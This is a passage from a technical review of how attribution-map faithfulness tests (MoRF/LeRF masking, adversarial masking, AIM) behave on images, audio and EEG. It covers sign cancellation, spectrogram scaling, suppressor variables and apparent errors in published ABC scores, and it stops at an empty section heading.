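The decoder is as sensitive to the most negative features as to the most positive ones, so the signed MoRF and LeRF curves coincide and the ABC is zero, as for a random map. But the map's top two features add $8e$, while a random pair adds $5.4e$ on average, so the map would have scored above chance on a MoRF test alone.

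Suppose the same features are masked with zeros instead, and every input value is 1. In the signed order, masking the top two features lowers the score by 8, and masking the bottom two raises it by 8. In the order by size, the top two are 5 and −5, so their effects cancel and the score doesn't change. The bottom two cancel as well. The signed order, which failed under adversarial masking, now gives the largest possible gap between masking the top and bottom features, while the order by size, which did better in that test, gives no gap, even though the network and gradients are the same in both tests.

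Jang and colleagues found this cancellation in real data, with a network that predicts deaths from intensive-care records. They masked the top 10% of points and counted how often the prediction stayed the same, so a lower figure is better. Signed integrated gradients scored 0.855 and the unsigned version 0.974. They concluded that such tests reward methods for lining up the signs. Their replacement removes points one after another, in order of absolute attribution, and adds up the size of every change in the output $F$:

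$$\mathrm{CPD}=\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\big\lVert F(x_k)-F(x_{k+1})\big\rVert_1$$

where $x_k$ is the input after $k$ removals. Higher is better, and with 50 removals the order reversed, to 0.342 for the unsigned version and 0.248 for the signed one. This measure has a loophole too, which Jang and colleagues acknowledge. A method could inflate its score by alternating positive and negative points, since every swing of the output counts.

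Different sign conventions can also look like a failure to transfer. Hsieh and colleagues take absolute values when they combine an image's colour channels, so their "gradient" map for images is already unsigned. For sound and EEG, they test signed and unsigned gradients separately. If "the gradient" ranks lower on EEG than on images, a researcher should first compare the image result with the unsigned EEG gradient.

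### Waveforms

Exact symmetry between positive and negative gradients is nearly the norm in a waveform, though it would be a coincidence in most images. Suppose a network detects a tone by multiplying each sample of the waveform by the corresponding sample of a stored cosine of the same frequency, then summing the products. The gradient is the stored cosine, which is positive for half of each cycle and negative for the other half.

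Whether the gradient keeps its sign matters even more when the feature unit is a time window. The signed gradient sums to zero over a full cycle, so a window with a large effect on the output gets the same total as one with no effect. The absolute gradient averages $2/\pi$ (about 0.64). If the tone is in step with the stored cosine, gradient × input is a squared cosine, which averages 0.5. Neither of these sums to zero. Hsieh and colleagues did measure an ABC close to zero for the signed gradient on waveforms with adversarial masking.

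Neighbouring samples also largely repeat each other. At 16,000 samples a second, one cycle of a 200 Hz tone takes 80 samples. If the average of its two neighbours replaces one sample of a pure tone, the sample changes by

$$x_i-\frac{x_{i-1}+x_{i+1}}{2}=x_i\Big(1-\cos\frac{2\pi f}{f_s}\Big)$$

where $f$ is the frequency of the tone and $f_s$ the sampling rate. At 200 Hz the change is 0.3% of the sample's value. At 4,000 Hz it is 100%. The same operator therefore hardly touches the pitch of a voice but can wipe out much of the hiss of an "s". A low ABC from this kind of masking might only mean that the operator removed almost nothing.

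Yeh and colleagues similarly argue that deleting scattered pixels from a photograph loses little information because the surrounding pixels remain, so they delete squares instead. The equivalent for sound is to mask a window longer than a cycle, and Hsieh and colleagues do mask continuous stretches of waveform. Filling a long window with zeros creates a different problem. Silence is natural in a recording, but a sudden jump to silence and back makes a click at each edge, which spreads energy over many frequencies that the original sound may not have contained.

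Taking absolute values solves the cancellation at a price. An oscillating map changes frequency, as the Fourier series of an absolute cosine shows:

$$|\cos\theta|=\frac{2}{\pi}+\frac{4}{3\pi}\cos2\theta-\frac{4}{15\pi}\cos4\theta+\cdots$$

For a 10 Hz map, $\theta=2\pi\cdot10t$, and taking the absolute value leaves no 10 Hz term. The largest oscillation is at 20 Hz, with an amplitude of 0.42, and the next is at 40 Hz, with 0.08. Hsieh and colleagues also find a dominant component near 20 Hz in the absolute map of a 10 Hz example. In motor imagery, a decoder that relies on the 10 Hz rhythm would therefore appear to rely on a 20 Hz one. This error would be easy to miss because the motor cortex has a real rhythm near 20 Hz that also changes with movement.

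They tested the explanation on the flicker task. When an unsigned map marked a frequency as important, they masked the component at half that frequency instead. AOC, ABC and AUC improved for several unsigned methods. They treat this as a diagnostic, not a full correction, because the EEG response to a flicker itself contains multiples of the flicker rate. If a decoder uses the 20 Hz response to a 10 Hz flicker, halving the frequency would wrongly mask the 10 Hz component instead of the 20 Hz one. It is safer to transform the signed map into frequencies before taking magnitudes.

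### The same total in time and in frequency

Since a waveform and its Fourier transform hold the same information, it might seem not to matter which of the two a map describes. For gradient × input, the total is indeed the same. Let $X_k$ and $G_k$ be the Fourier transforms of the input and of its gradient over $N$ samples, with phases $\phi_k$ and $\gamma_k$. Parseval's identity gives

$$\sum_n g_nx_n=\frac1N\sum_k\mathrm{Re}(G_k^{*}X_k)=\frac1N\sum_k|G_k|\,|X_k|\cos(\phi_k-\gamma_k)$$

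where the star marks the complex conjugate. Each term in the sums over $k$ is the gradient × input attribution of one frequency.

The same total attribution can be spread very differently in time and in frequency. If the input is one second of a 10 Hz cosine at 128 samples a second, and the network's gradient is the same cosine, the attributions in time sum to 64 over 128 samples, with no sample above 1. In frequency, the transform lists 10 Hz as both a positive and a negative frequency. Each of those entries gets 32, and the rest get zero. If the input and gradient are instead the same single click, one sample holds all the attribution in time, while in frequency the total spreads evenly over all the components.

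Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025), in *Time series saliency maps*, built a small network by hand to show how the domain of an attribution map affects what a reader can learn from it. The network distinguishes tones near 1 Hz from tones near 4 Hz using two filters that split the spectrum at 2.5 Hz. In the time domain, integrated gradients marks points at regular intervals, which explains little about how the network decides. In the frequency domain, it marks 1 Hz for one class and 4 Hz for the other. Both maps satisfy completeness, and their attributions sum to the same total.

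*Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2023) proved that converting LRP scores from time to frequency also preserves their total. Squared gradients keep the same total too, after division by $N$. The total of absolute scores can change, which is another reason to choose the domain before removing the signs.

The spread affects masking tests. In the 10 Hz example, zeroing the best 10% of samples (13 of 128) lowers the score by about a fifth, while zeroing the single frequency of 10 Hz removes all of it. An MoRF curve would therefore fall much faster for frequencies than for samples, even with the same network, input and attribution method. A higher ABC for frequencies than for time windows may only show that the relevant information is more concentrated in frequency, so it is not evidence that a method is more faithful there. Comparing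 methods within one domain avoids this problem.

### Spectrograms

Spectrogram magnitudes, like pixel values, are never negative, but position matters differently in a spectrogram than in a photograph. An object in a photograph usually stays the same object when it is moved up or across. In a spectrogram, moving a sound along the time axis only changes when it occurs, while moving it along the frequency axis changes its pitch and can turn it into a different sound.

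Spectrograms also repeat information across widely spaced rows. A voice with a pitch of 200 Hz has energy at multiples of 200 Hz, so with rows about 16 Hz apart, roughly every thirteenth row is bright and the rows between are quieter. If a masking operator removes one bright row, a network can still infer the pitch from the spacing of the others. An interpolating operator fills in the removed row from its neighbours, which may carry little information about it.

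Noisy linear interpolation treats the time and frequency axes alike. In a patch of even colour, the filled value equals the original, so the operator preserves most of a photograph. For a steady tone that is one row high, with strength 1 and silence above and below, only the two neighbours in time contribute. Each has a weight of 1/6, so the filled value is 1/3 and two thirds of the tone is lost. In practice the loss is smaller, because the window function in the short-time Fourier transform spreads a tone over a few rows. The operator still removes much more of a narrow tone than of broad noise, and two sound collections could produce different results for this reason alone.

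Dropping the phase limits what an attribution map can show. In Parseval's identity, each frequency's attribution contains the factor $\cos(\phi_k-\gamma_k)$, where $\phi_k$ and $\gamma_k$ are the phases of the signal and the gradient. Even a loud frequency with a large gradient gets an attribution of zero if these phases are a quarter of a cycle apart. A network that takes only magnitudes as input cannot use this phase difference, and its map has no score for it. A network that takes the waveform as input can use it, which is why the formula of Vielhaben and colleagues for time-frequency scores includes the phase of every component. A magnitude network and a waveform network may therefore classify a recording equally well and have faithful maps that differ.

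Many audio networks take the logarithm of the spectrogram as input, where zero does not mean silence. On a decibel scale, zero is the reference level the researcher chose, and silence is far below it. Researchers often set the loudest bin to 0 dB, which makes all the others negative. Masking with zeros then raises every masked bin to the level of the loudest one. If the researcher has instead subtracted the average level from the data, zero means average loudness.

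Gradient × input depends on the arbitrary choice of decibel reference. A bin at −60 dB with a gradient of 0.1 has an attribution of −6. If another researcher chooses a reference 80 dB lower, the same bin reads 20 dB. If they also adjust the network's bias terms to match, the network gives identical outputs for every sound, but the bin's attribution is now +2. Integrated gradients has the same weakness if the baseline is zero on both scales. Using the same physical sound, such as near-silence, as the baseline on both scales avoids this problem.

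The logarithm also changes the size of gradients. Write $m$ for the magnitude in a bin and $y=\ln(m+c)$ for the value that enters the network, where the small constant $c$ keeps the logarithm finite. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial m}=\frac{1}{m+c}\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial y}$$

Suppose two bins have magnitudes 1 and 0.01, $c$ is negligible, and the network is equally sensitive to both logarithms. The gradient with respect to magnitude is then 100 times larger in the quiet bin, so a map of that gradient would highlight near-silence. Multiplying by the magnitude $m$ cancels this difference, so gradient × input gives the two bins equal scores.

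Masking tests have the same ambiguity. An adversarial step that adds 0.01 to each magnitude raises the loud bin, at 1, by 1% and doubles the quiet bin, at 0.01. The quiet bin's logarithm rises by 0.69, while the linear approximation predicts a rise of 1. A step of fixed size in the logarithm instead multiplies or divides every magnitude by the same factor. Researchers can avoid the magnification by computing maps and masks on the logarithmic values, but it returns if the network takes the logarithm internally. Spectrogram results are therefore comparable only if the studies used the same scale.

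### Mixed signals at the electrodes

EEG has the sign problems of waveforms and adds one in space. Volume conduction, the spread of activity through the head, mixes the sources linearly, so the voltages $x$ at one instant are

$$x=As+\varepsilon$$

where $s$ holds the activity of the sources, $\varepsilon$ is noise, and each column of $A$ gives the strength and sign with which one source appears at the electrodes.

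Neighbouring EEG electrodes record much of the same activity, so masking one by interpolating from the others can restore much of what the mask was supposed to remove. Setting one electrode to zero while its neighbours stay active produces a pattern more like a disconnected electrode than a change in brain activity. Kawai, Tachikawa and colleagues (2022), in *Compensated Integrated Gradients for Reliable Explanation of Electroencephalogram Signal Classification*, describe the zero input as the usual baseline for integrated gradients, but often an inappropriate one. They estimate a correction from the Shapley values of an example trial and add it to the attribution maps of other trials.

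Frequency bands are no easier to isolate. In *Explain EEG-based End-to-end Deep Learning Models in the Frequency Domain*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) argue that masking one band at a time misses the coupling between EEG frequencies. They also note that trials vary much more between people than within one person, so a replacement for masked content that looks normal for the whole data set may look abnormal for a given person. Their method learns replacements for all frequencies together and pulls them towards the data of the training subject closest to the trial.

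### Electrodes that hold no signal of interest

Volume conduction has a stranger consequence, which Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain with two channels. The first records the brain signal of interest $s$ plus a disturbance $n$, such as the heartbeat. The second records only the disturbance:

$$x_1=s+n,\qquad x_2=n$$

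Suppose one electrode records the brain signal $s$ plus noise, $x_1=s+n$, and a second records only the noise, $x_2=n$. A decoder that computes $x_1-x_2$ recovers $s$ perfectly. Its gradient is $(1,-1)$, so both electrodes get weights of equal magnitude, although the second records none of the brain signal.

To test whether the decoder relies on the second electrode, let $s$ be +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and let $n$ be normally distributed noise with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The intact decoder makes no errors. With $x_2$ set to zero, its output is $s+n$ and its accuracy falls to 69%. With $x_1$ set to zero, the output is $-n$ and accuracy is at chance, 50%. Replacing either electrode's value with the other's makes the output always zero, so accuracy is again at chance. An adversarial step of size $e$ at either electrode moves the output $e$ closer to the wrong class.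 Zeroing ranks the first electrode above the second and the other two operators rank them equally, but the second electrode matters under all three, so a faithful map has to give it credit.

A neuroscientist may want a different map. Haufe and colleagues call the decoder's weights $w$ a filter, which describes how to combine the electrodes to extract the signal. An activation pattern $a$ describes where the signal appears. For a linear decoder with one output $\hat s=w^{\top}x$, the pattern follows from the filter and the covariance matrix $\Sigma_x$ of the recordings:

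$$a=\frac{\Sigma_x\,w}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat s)}$$

In the example, the covariance of $x_1$ with the output equals the variance of $s$, and that of $x_2$ is zero, so the filter $(1,-1)$ becomes the pattern $(1,0)$. A surgeon trying to locate a brain function needs the pattern, whereas the filter is needed to find out what will break the decoder.

The uninformative electrode can even get the larger weight. In another of their examples, two classes differ only in the average value of $x_1$, but the noise in the two channels is correlated. The best linear classifier gives $x_2$ twice the weight of $x_1$. The correlation with the class label is 0.83 for $x_1$ alone, 0.04 for $x_2$ alone, and 0.92 for the weighted combination. Uninformative time points can also get weight. If a decoder subtracts the activity before a stimulus from the activity after it, a faithful map will mark a period before the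 brain could have responded.

Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out when one appears. If the noise in the two features has standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$, the best linear classifier has weights in the ratio

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1}=-c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

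With uncorrelated noise the second weight is zero. EEG is likely to contain suppressors, since volume conduction sends the same disturbance to many electrodes. Wilming and colleagues also showed that a simple masking test gives the suppressor positive importance whenever $c$ is not zero. They count this against masking tests because they call a feature important only if it is statistically associated with the class, and a suppressor is not. If faithfulness is defined as agreement with what the network relied on, the masking test's result is correct.

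In a nonlinear decoder, the credit can change from trial to trial. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, use two signals $s_1$ and $s_2$ and a disturbance $d$, with

$$x_1=s_1+d,\qquad x_2=s_2-d,\qquad x_3=d$$

The class depends on whether $s_1$ and $s_2$ have the same sign, and the best decoder computes $(x_1-x_3)(x_2+x_3)$. Its gradient with respect to the suppressor $x_3$ is $s_1-s_2$, so the score for $x_3$ can be large and positive in one trial, large and negative in the next, and close to zero when the signals are nearly equal. Averaging signed maps over many trials could cancel these scores, although the decoder uses $x_3$ to clean both signals in every trial. Gjølbye and colleagues propose a local version of the activation pattern that gives $x_3$ a score of zero, which is correct if the goal is to locate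 the signals.

When an EEG expert sees a bright spot over an electrode far from the motor cortex, the map may be wrong, or the decoder may be using that electrode to subtract noise. In simulated recordings, if a researcher adds a signal at known electrodes and counts every other electrode the map highlights as an error, a faithful map of a noise-cancelling decoder will score worse. Researchers can avoid this by keeping the noise independent between electrodes, which makes the simulation less like EEG, or by checking which electrodes the trained decoder needs.

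## One protocol applied to images, audio and EEG

Testing whether a faithfulness ranking from images holds for sound or EEG requires running the same test on all three. Hsieh and colleagues came closest to doing this in May 2026 with Adversarial Information Masking (AIM). They masked features in most-relevant-first (MoRF) and least-relevant-first (LeRF) order on images, sound and EEG, using three masking operators, and reported AOC, AUC and ABC for every combination.

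### Data, networks and attribution methods

The study used nine data sets, three each for images, audio and EEG, and fed the audio to some networks as waveforms and to others as spectrograms.

| Input | Data sets | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Images | ImageNet, pet photographs, brain MRI scans | ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B0, RepVGG-B0 |
| Waveforms | Spoken digits (AudioMNIST), two collections of environmental sounds (ESC-50 and MSOS) | AudioNet, Res1dNet31 |
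| Spectrograms | The same three | AlexNet, CNN14 |
| EEG | Motor imagery, error responses, flicker responses | EEGNet, SCCNet, InterpretableCNN |

The networks have very different origins and training data. In *Interpreting and Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Classification of Audio Signals*, Becker, Ackermann and colleagues (2018) designed AudioNet and adapted AlexNet for their own collection of 30,000 spoken digits. Kong, Cao and colleagues (2019) introduced Res1dNet31 and CNN14 in *PANNs* and trained them on 1.9 million clips covering 527 kinds of sound. The EEG decoders are compact networks, each trained on a single person's recordings.

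The study covers 48 configurations: 9 for images, 12 for audio and 27 for EEG. Each EEG decoder counts three times because the researchers masked electrodes, time windows and frequencies separately.

The attribution methods also differ. The image tests use eight: Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM, Smooth Grad-CAM++, the gradient, SmoothGrad, gradient × input and integrated gradients. The sound and EEG tests omit the four class activation methods and use ten: signed and absolute versions of the other four, plus SmoothGrad-squared and VarGrad. All the tests use a random map as the control.

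### How the adversarial copy is made

Zero masking needs no explanation. For adversarial masking, Hsieh and colleagues first make an altered copy of each input by projected gradient descent, a standard way of attacking a network. Starting near the original, they repeatedly step in the direction that raises the loss $L$:

$$x_{t+1}=\Pi_\epsilon\Big(x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x_t),y)\big)\Big)$$

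Here $f$ is the network, $y$ is the correct label and $\alpha$ is the step size. After each of the ten steps, $\Pi_\epsilon$ pulls the result back to within a distance $\epsilon$ of the original input. To mask a feature, they replace its value with the value at the same position in the copy.

They choose $\epsilon$ so that replacing every feature lowers accuracy to about chance, which gives the masking curves a sensible floor. Without this limit, an attack could make a two-class decoder reliably wrong, pushing its accuracy far below 50%.

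However, the copy may still hold information about the class, although Hsieh and colleagues describe the attack as strong enough to eliminate it. Accuracy would also be 50% if the decoder were confidently right on half the copies and confidently wrong on the other half, and another network might classify all of them correctly. The operator measures how easily a particular network can be misled through a feature, which is close to what faithfulness is about but isn't the same as removing the feature's information.

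The attack also changes all the features together, while the test copies over only some of them, so a partly masked input is not the worst case for those features. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues, 2020) instead runs a separate attack on each set of features to find the smallest change within the set that alters the prediction. The AIM version needs only one attack per input.

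### Interpolation for electrodes, time windows and frequencies

The interpolation operator is based on the noisy linear interpolation that Rong and colleagues designed for photographs. Hsieh and colleagues apply it almost unchanged to images and spectrograms. For EEG, they keep the same weights for four direct and four diagonal neighbours, but choose the neighbours by electrode position on the scalp. Electrodes at the edge of the cap have fewer than eight neighbours, so the rule suits them less well.

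For time windows, in EEG and waveforms alike, they mask one continuous stretch and fill it with a random curve. The curve has to pass through three original values, at the start, middle and end of the stretch. It comes from fractional Brownian motion, a family of random processes whose covariance at times $t_1$ and $t_2$ is

$$\tfrac12\big(|t_1|^{2H}+|t_2|^{2H}-|t_1-t_2|^{2H}\big)$$

A large $H$ gives smooth, drifting curves and a small one gives jagged curves. Setting $H=0.00001$ is meant to keep the fill from continuing any pattern in the surrounding signal. At that value, all three terms in the covariance are almost exactly 1 for any two different times, so the covariance is about one half whether the times are a millisecond or a second apart. The variance at a single time is about 1. Neighbouring samples are therefore no more alike than distant ones, and the fill is close to white noise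 around a common level. Real EEG and speech change much more smoothly, so the operator is better thought of as noise than as interpolation.

For frequencies, they choose a continuous band that holds a given share of the signal's power. They fit a smooth curve to the spectrum outside the band,

$$P(f)=a_0+\frac{a_1}{f}+\frac{a_2}{f^2}+\frac{a_3}{f^3}$$

and use it to replace the amplitudes inside. The form reflects the fact that the power of brain activity tends to fall off roughly as $1/f$. A 10 Hz peak caused by a flickering light would be flattened into the background. The original phases stay in place, though, so a decoder that uses the timing of the oscillation may still have something to go on.

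Operators that change with the feature unit are common in EEG work. *EEG-Xplain* (2026), a framework for explaining large pretrained EEG models, replaces electrodes with channel averages, and time segments with Gaussian noise of matching mean and variance. It also subtracts the score of a random order. Such choices are reasonable for each unit, but they mean that "interpolation" in the AIM results refers to several operators.

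### The best method depends on the operator

The table gives the method with the highest ABC in each case, averaged over data sets and networks.

| Input | Adversarial | Interpolation | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Smooth Grad-CAM++, 0.538 | Grad-CAM, 0.596 | Grad-CAM, 0.555 |
| Waveforms | Absolute gradient, 0.261 | Absolute integrated gradients, 0.307 | Absolute integrated gradients, 0.302 |
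| Spectrograms | Absolute SmoothGrad, 0.431 | Gradient, 0.657 | SmoothGrad, 0.268 |
| EEG electrodes | SmoothGrad-squared, 0.137 | Integrated gradients, 0.166 | Integrated gradients, 0.500 |
| EEG time windows | SmoothGrad-squared, 0.098 | Absolute gradient × input, 0.103 | Integrated gradients, 0.501 |
| EEG frequencies | Gradient, 0.258 | SmoothGrad, 0.234 | SmoothGrad, 0.735 |

In every row, the method that ranks first under adversarial masking does not rank first under either of the other two operators. Some of these changes mean little, because on images Grad-CAM is only 0.005 behind Smooth Grad-CAM++ under adversarial masking, and on EEG electrodes the absolute gradient and absolute SmoothGrad both match SmoothGrad-squared to three decimals.

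Other changes are large. Integrated gradients on EEG electrodes scores 0.500 with zeros and 0.010 with adversarial values, where a random map scores 0.001. A researcher who ran only one of these tests would recommend the method or call it useless, depending on which test it was. The signed gradient on spectrograms drops from 0.657 with interpolation to 0.003 with adversarial values.

Some of the published ABC figures are doubtful. ABC should equal AOC + AUC − 1, and averaging over data sets doesn't change that. The best scores under adversarial masking satisfy this rule to within 0.002. For integrated gradients on zeroed time windows, however, the published AOC and AUC imply an ABC of 0.195, while the published ABC is 0.501. SmoothGrad on zeroed frequencies should have 0.364 instead of 0.735, and the gradient on interpolated spectrograms 0.457 instead of 0.657. The large reversals remain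 after this correction, since integrated gradients on zeroed electrodes only drops to 0.458. But the sizes of the EEG scores under zero masking can't be trusted.

A fourfold difference between image and electrode scores in the same column also doesn't mean that the image maps are four times as faithful, because the inputs differ in their number of features and in how concentrated the information is among them. Class activation maps, which take the top four places for images under adversarial masking, weren't tested on the signals.

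### Signed and unsigned gradients

The clearest pattern in the signal results concerns the sign. These are the ABC scores of the plain gradient, with the signed version first and the absolute version second:

| Input | Adversarial | Interpolation | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waveforms | 0.007 / 0.261 | 0.015 / 0.078 | 0.010 / 0.108 |
| Spectrograms | 0.003 / 0.427 | 0.657 / 0.367 | 0.267 / 0.228 |
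| EEG electrodes | 0.002 / 0.137 | 0.024 / 0.142 | 0.148 / 0.178 |
| EEG time windows | 0.007 / 0.048 | 0.014 / 0.102 | 0.187 / 0.395 |
| EEG frequencies | 0.258 / 0.145 | 0.232 / 0.203 | 0.718 / 0.489 |

Under adversarial masking, the signed gradient scores close to zero except on EEG frequencies, and signed SmoothGrad scores nearly the same. Signed gradient × input and integrated gradients do slightly better, but outside the frequency tests neither scores above 0.045.

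The signed gradient's ABC is probably near zero because a signed ranking puts strongly negative features at the bottom, although the network is sensitive to them. This is what the calculation with positive and negative gradients predicted. On spectrograms, the signed gradient has an AOC of 0.594, a little above the random map's 0.571, so its top-ranked features matter somewhat more than random ones. Its AUC is 0.402, below the random map's 0.429, so its bottom-ranked features also matter more than random ones. The same happens on waveforms and electrodes. The near-zero ABC means that sorting gradient values from most positive to most negative is a poor way to rank sensitivity, not that the values are wrong.

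EEG frequencies are an exception, probably because of how the map is converted to the frequency domain. In an example with a 10 Hz wave, Hsieh and colleagues transform the map over time into frequencies. If they always do this, each frequency's score is the magnitude of an oscillation in the gradient and cannot be negative. The "signed" gradient is then already unsigned in the frequency domain, where the masking takes place. Taking absolute values before the transform only distorts the map, because it shifts a 10 Hz oscillation to 20 Hz.

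The half-frequency check on the flicker task fits this account, since it improved the scores of the absolute versions of the gradient, gradient × input, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. Halving the frequencies for the signed maps as well would be a useful control. If the doubling is the cause, the signed maps' scores should get worse. If they improve, low frequencies may instead matter more to these decoders.

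### Do the first-order predictions hold?

If the network is roughly linear between the original input and the masked one, adversarial masking should favour the absolute gradient and zero masking should favour gradient × input. The AIM tables can be used to check this prediction.

For adversarial masking, the prediction matches the results well on signals. The absolute gradient or one of its smoothed variants ranks first on waveforms, spectrograms and electrodes, and the size of the gradient's oscillation ranks first on frequencies. The prediction fits less well on time windows, where SmoothGrad-squared scores 0.098 and VarGrad 0.093, about twice the absolute gradient's 0.048.

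This success is suspect because the attack uses the gradient to decide how to change each feature, which gives a map of gradient sizes an advantage even if it isn't a better explanation. In 2020, Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues similarly found that the plain gradient was competitive with supposedly better methods in their adversarial tests, and they guessed that it benefited from having no baseline value. Maps also tend to do better on tests that share their assumptions. In the same study, SHAP and integrated gradients with a zero baseline did much better when the masking test filled features with values near zero, and much worse when it filled them with 0.75, 1 or random values.

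The prediction works well for zero masking when only the MoRF order is considered. Integrated gradients, whose zero baseline matches the masking operator, has the highest AOC on images (0.843), electrodes (0.941) and time windows (0.653), and ties with gradient × input for the highest on waveforms (0.822).

On waveforms, signed gradient × input does poorly in the LeRF order. Its AOC is close to that of absolute gradient × input (0.822 against 0.814), but its AUC is much lower (0.310 against 0.475). The signed ranking silences the most negative stretches first. According to the linear formula, this should help the correct class, but accuracy falls quickly. Silencing a loud stretch of speech is a drastic change, and the network apparently loses useful information even if the local slope implies a gain. The absolute version silences those stretches later and scores better on ABC.

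Images show a different split between the two masking orders. With zeros, Grad-CAM's AOC is 0.762 and the random map's is 0.763, so blacking out the pixels Grad-CAM ranks highest does no more damage than blacking out random ones. Grad-CAM scores higher on ABC only because of its AUC, which is 0.788 against 0.226 for the random map. Grad-CAM marks compact regions, so masking in LeRF order leaves a patch of the picture intact until late in the process. The random map scatters black pixels, which spoil the whole picture whether or not the network relied on the pixels they replace. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) reports the same kind of problem more widely, finding that deleting pixels, blurring them or replacing them with the channel mean often failed to separate real attribution maps from random ones.

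### The spectrogram results

Replacing input values with zeros should favour gradient × input, but on spectrograms the signed gradient scores 0.267 and gradient × input only 0.166. The signed gradient also leads on AOC alone, 0.940 to 0.875. With interpolation, the signed gradient (0.657) and signed SmoothGrad (0.655) score highest, far ahead of their absolute versions.

In a linear model, sorting by the signed gradient would be ideal if the mask lowered every bin by about the same amount. Zeroing could do this if all the values were positive and of similar size, but that seems unlikely here. Becker and colleagues converted their spectrograms to decibels and subtracted the training-set average at every point, so zero meant an average level of sound. If the AIM experiments kept this preparation, zeroing lowers bins that are louder than average and raises quieter ones, and gradient × input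 should still rank first. CNN14 takes a log-mel spectrogram, which groups frequencies roughly as human hearing does and stores values as logarithms, so zero isn't silence there either. The scale explains why zero masking isn't deletion on a spectrogram, but not why the signed gradient and signed SmoothGrad rank in the top two under two different operators.

The averages may overstate how much there is to explain. The signed gradient's 0.267 under zeros has a standard deviation of 0.390 over three data sets and two networks, so most of the score probably comes from a minority of the six combinations. Its interpolation figure is among those that conflict with the published AOC and AUC. However, the corrected figure of 0.457 is still well above the 0.355 that the same correction gives the absolute gradient, so there is still something to explain.

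### Two adversarial tests that disagree on images

On images, the four class activation methods score between 0.522 and 0.538, above SmoothGrad at 0.404 and the gradient at 0.362. The image gradient is unsigned, so it should also have scored highest here if the adversarial operator simply rewarded gradient size.

Nieradzik and colleagues found the reverse in their own adversarial test, where SmoothGrad scored 0.562, the gradient 0.544 and the best class activation map 0.496. The two studies share two of their three image collections, ImageNet and the pets, and all three of the AIM image networks. The direction of the test doesn't explain the reversal. Nieradzik and colleagues restored the top-ranked pixels first, which is equivalent to following a LeRF curve backwards, and on AUC alone Grad-CAM (0.808) still scores well above SmoothGrad (0.720) in the AIM results.

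One possible reason is the strength of the attack. Nieradzik and colleagues changed each pixel by a single brightness level, where the linear approximation should be most accurate, while the AIM attack takes ten steps and has its strength tuned to each case. Convolutional networks also respond to patterns across neighbouring pixels. Grad-CAM copies whole regions of the adversarial image, which keeps those patterns intact, whereas a gradient map copies scattered pixels and breaks them up. This is a guess that an experiment could test by varying only the attack strength.

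Two tests that both use adversarial pixels, on largely the same networks, give opposite rankings of Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad on images. A reversal of that size between images and EEG therefore wouldn't by itself show that the difference in signal caused it.

### The random-map check

Hsieh and colleagues offer two arguments that their operator is more reliable than the others. One is that random maps score closer to zero:

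| Input | Adversarial | Interpolation | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.000 | 0.022 | −0.001 |
| Waveforms | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| Spectrograms | 0.001 | 0.088 | 0.002 |
| EEG electrodes | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.046 |
| EEG time windows | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.126 |
| EEG frequencies | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.069 |

No value in the adversarial column exceeds 0.003, and the worst value, 0.126, comes from zero masking of EEG time windows. The paper interprets this as a sign that zero masking by itself creates a gap between the curves.

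Reversing a random order gives another random order, so with enough random maps the MoRF and LeRF curves should coincide under any operator, however badly it distorts the input. On images, for example, zero masking passes with a random ABC of −0.001, even though it does not separate Grad-CAM from a random map in MoRF order. A random ABC near zero therefore does not show that an operator is sound, and distortion alone should not produce a value of 0.126. Other possible causes include too few random maps or a difference in how the test builds or averages the two curves.

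The accounting problem is the most obvious candidate. The random map's AOC and AUC on zeroed time windows are 0.521 and 0.460, which imply an ABC of −0.019. The implied values are −0.004 for electrodes and −0.020 for frequencies. If these values are right, most of the evidence that zero masking is biased on EEG disappears. The random map's spectrogram score under interpolation would also shrink, from 0.088 to 0.023.

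### Agreement between MoRF and LeRF rankings

The other argument is about consistency. Hsieh and colleagues ranked the attribution methods by the MoRF curve and again by the LeRF curve, then computed the correlation between the two rankings. They reported that their operator gave the highest correlation in 30 of the 48 configurations, against 10 for interpolation and 8 for zeros. Three equally good operators would each lead in about 16. Their full tables show their operator ahead in 31, because its audio count should be 9 instead of 8.

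Adversarial masking's advantage is clearest for electrodes. On motor imagery, it gave correlations between 0.82 and 0.83 for all three decoders, while masking with zeros gave −0.21, 0.42 and −0.35. But on ImageNet, interpolation did best with all three networks. On the flicker task's time windows, adversarial masking ranked last with two of the three decoders, falling to −0.04 for SCCNet.

Part of its success may come from the list of methods. Six of the ten methods for signals are unsigned and four are signed. Suppose that both orders place all six unsigned methods above the four signed ones, but agree on nothing else. The two groups then have average ranks of 3.5 and 8.5, and the expected rank correlation is

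$$\frac{6(3.5-5.5)^2+4(8.5-5.5)^2}{82.5}=\frac{60}{82.5}\approx0.73$$

where 82.5 is the total squared deviation of the ranks 1 to 10 from their mean of 5.5. The average scores under adversarial masking have just this split on waveforms, spectrograms and electrodes, in both orders. The correlations there run from about 0.61 to 0.91. They could largely reflect one fact, that unsigned maps do better, instead of any fine agreement about which method is best. Recomputing them within the unsigned group would settle the matter.

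With zero masking, the MoRF and LeRF rankings were negatively correlated in six of the nine image configurations, as earlier image work would suggest. For AudioNet on waveforms, however, zero masking gave consistency figures of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.88 on the three sound collections, compared with 0.50 to 0.65 for Res1dNet31 on the same sounds. Becker and colleagues padded their recordings with zeros at random positions during training, so if the AIM version of AudioNet was trained similarly, its training data already included long stretches of silence. The failure of zero masking on photographs evidently doesn't carry over to every waveform network, and the training data may matter as much as the type of signal.

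### How much can be compared

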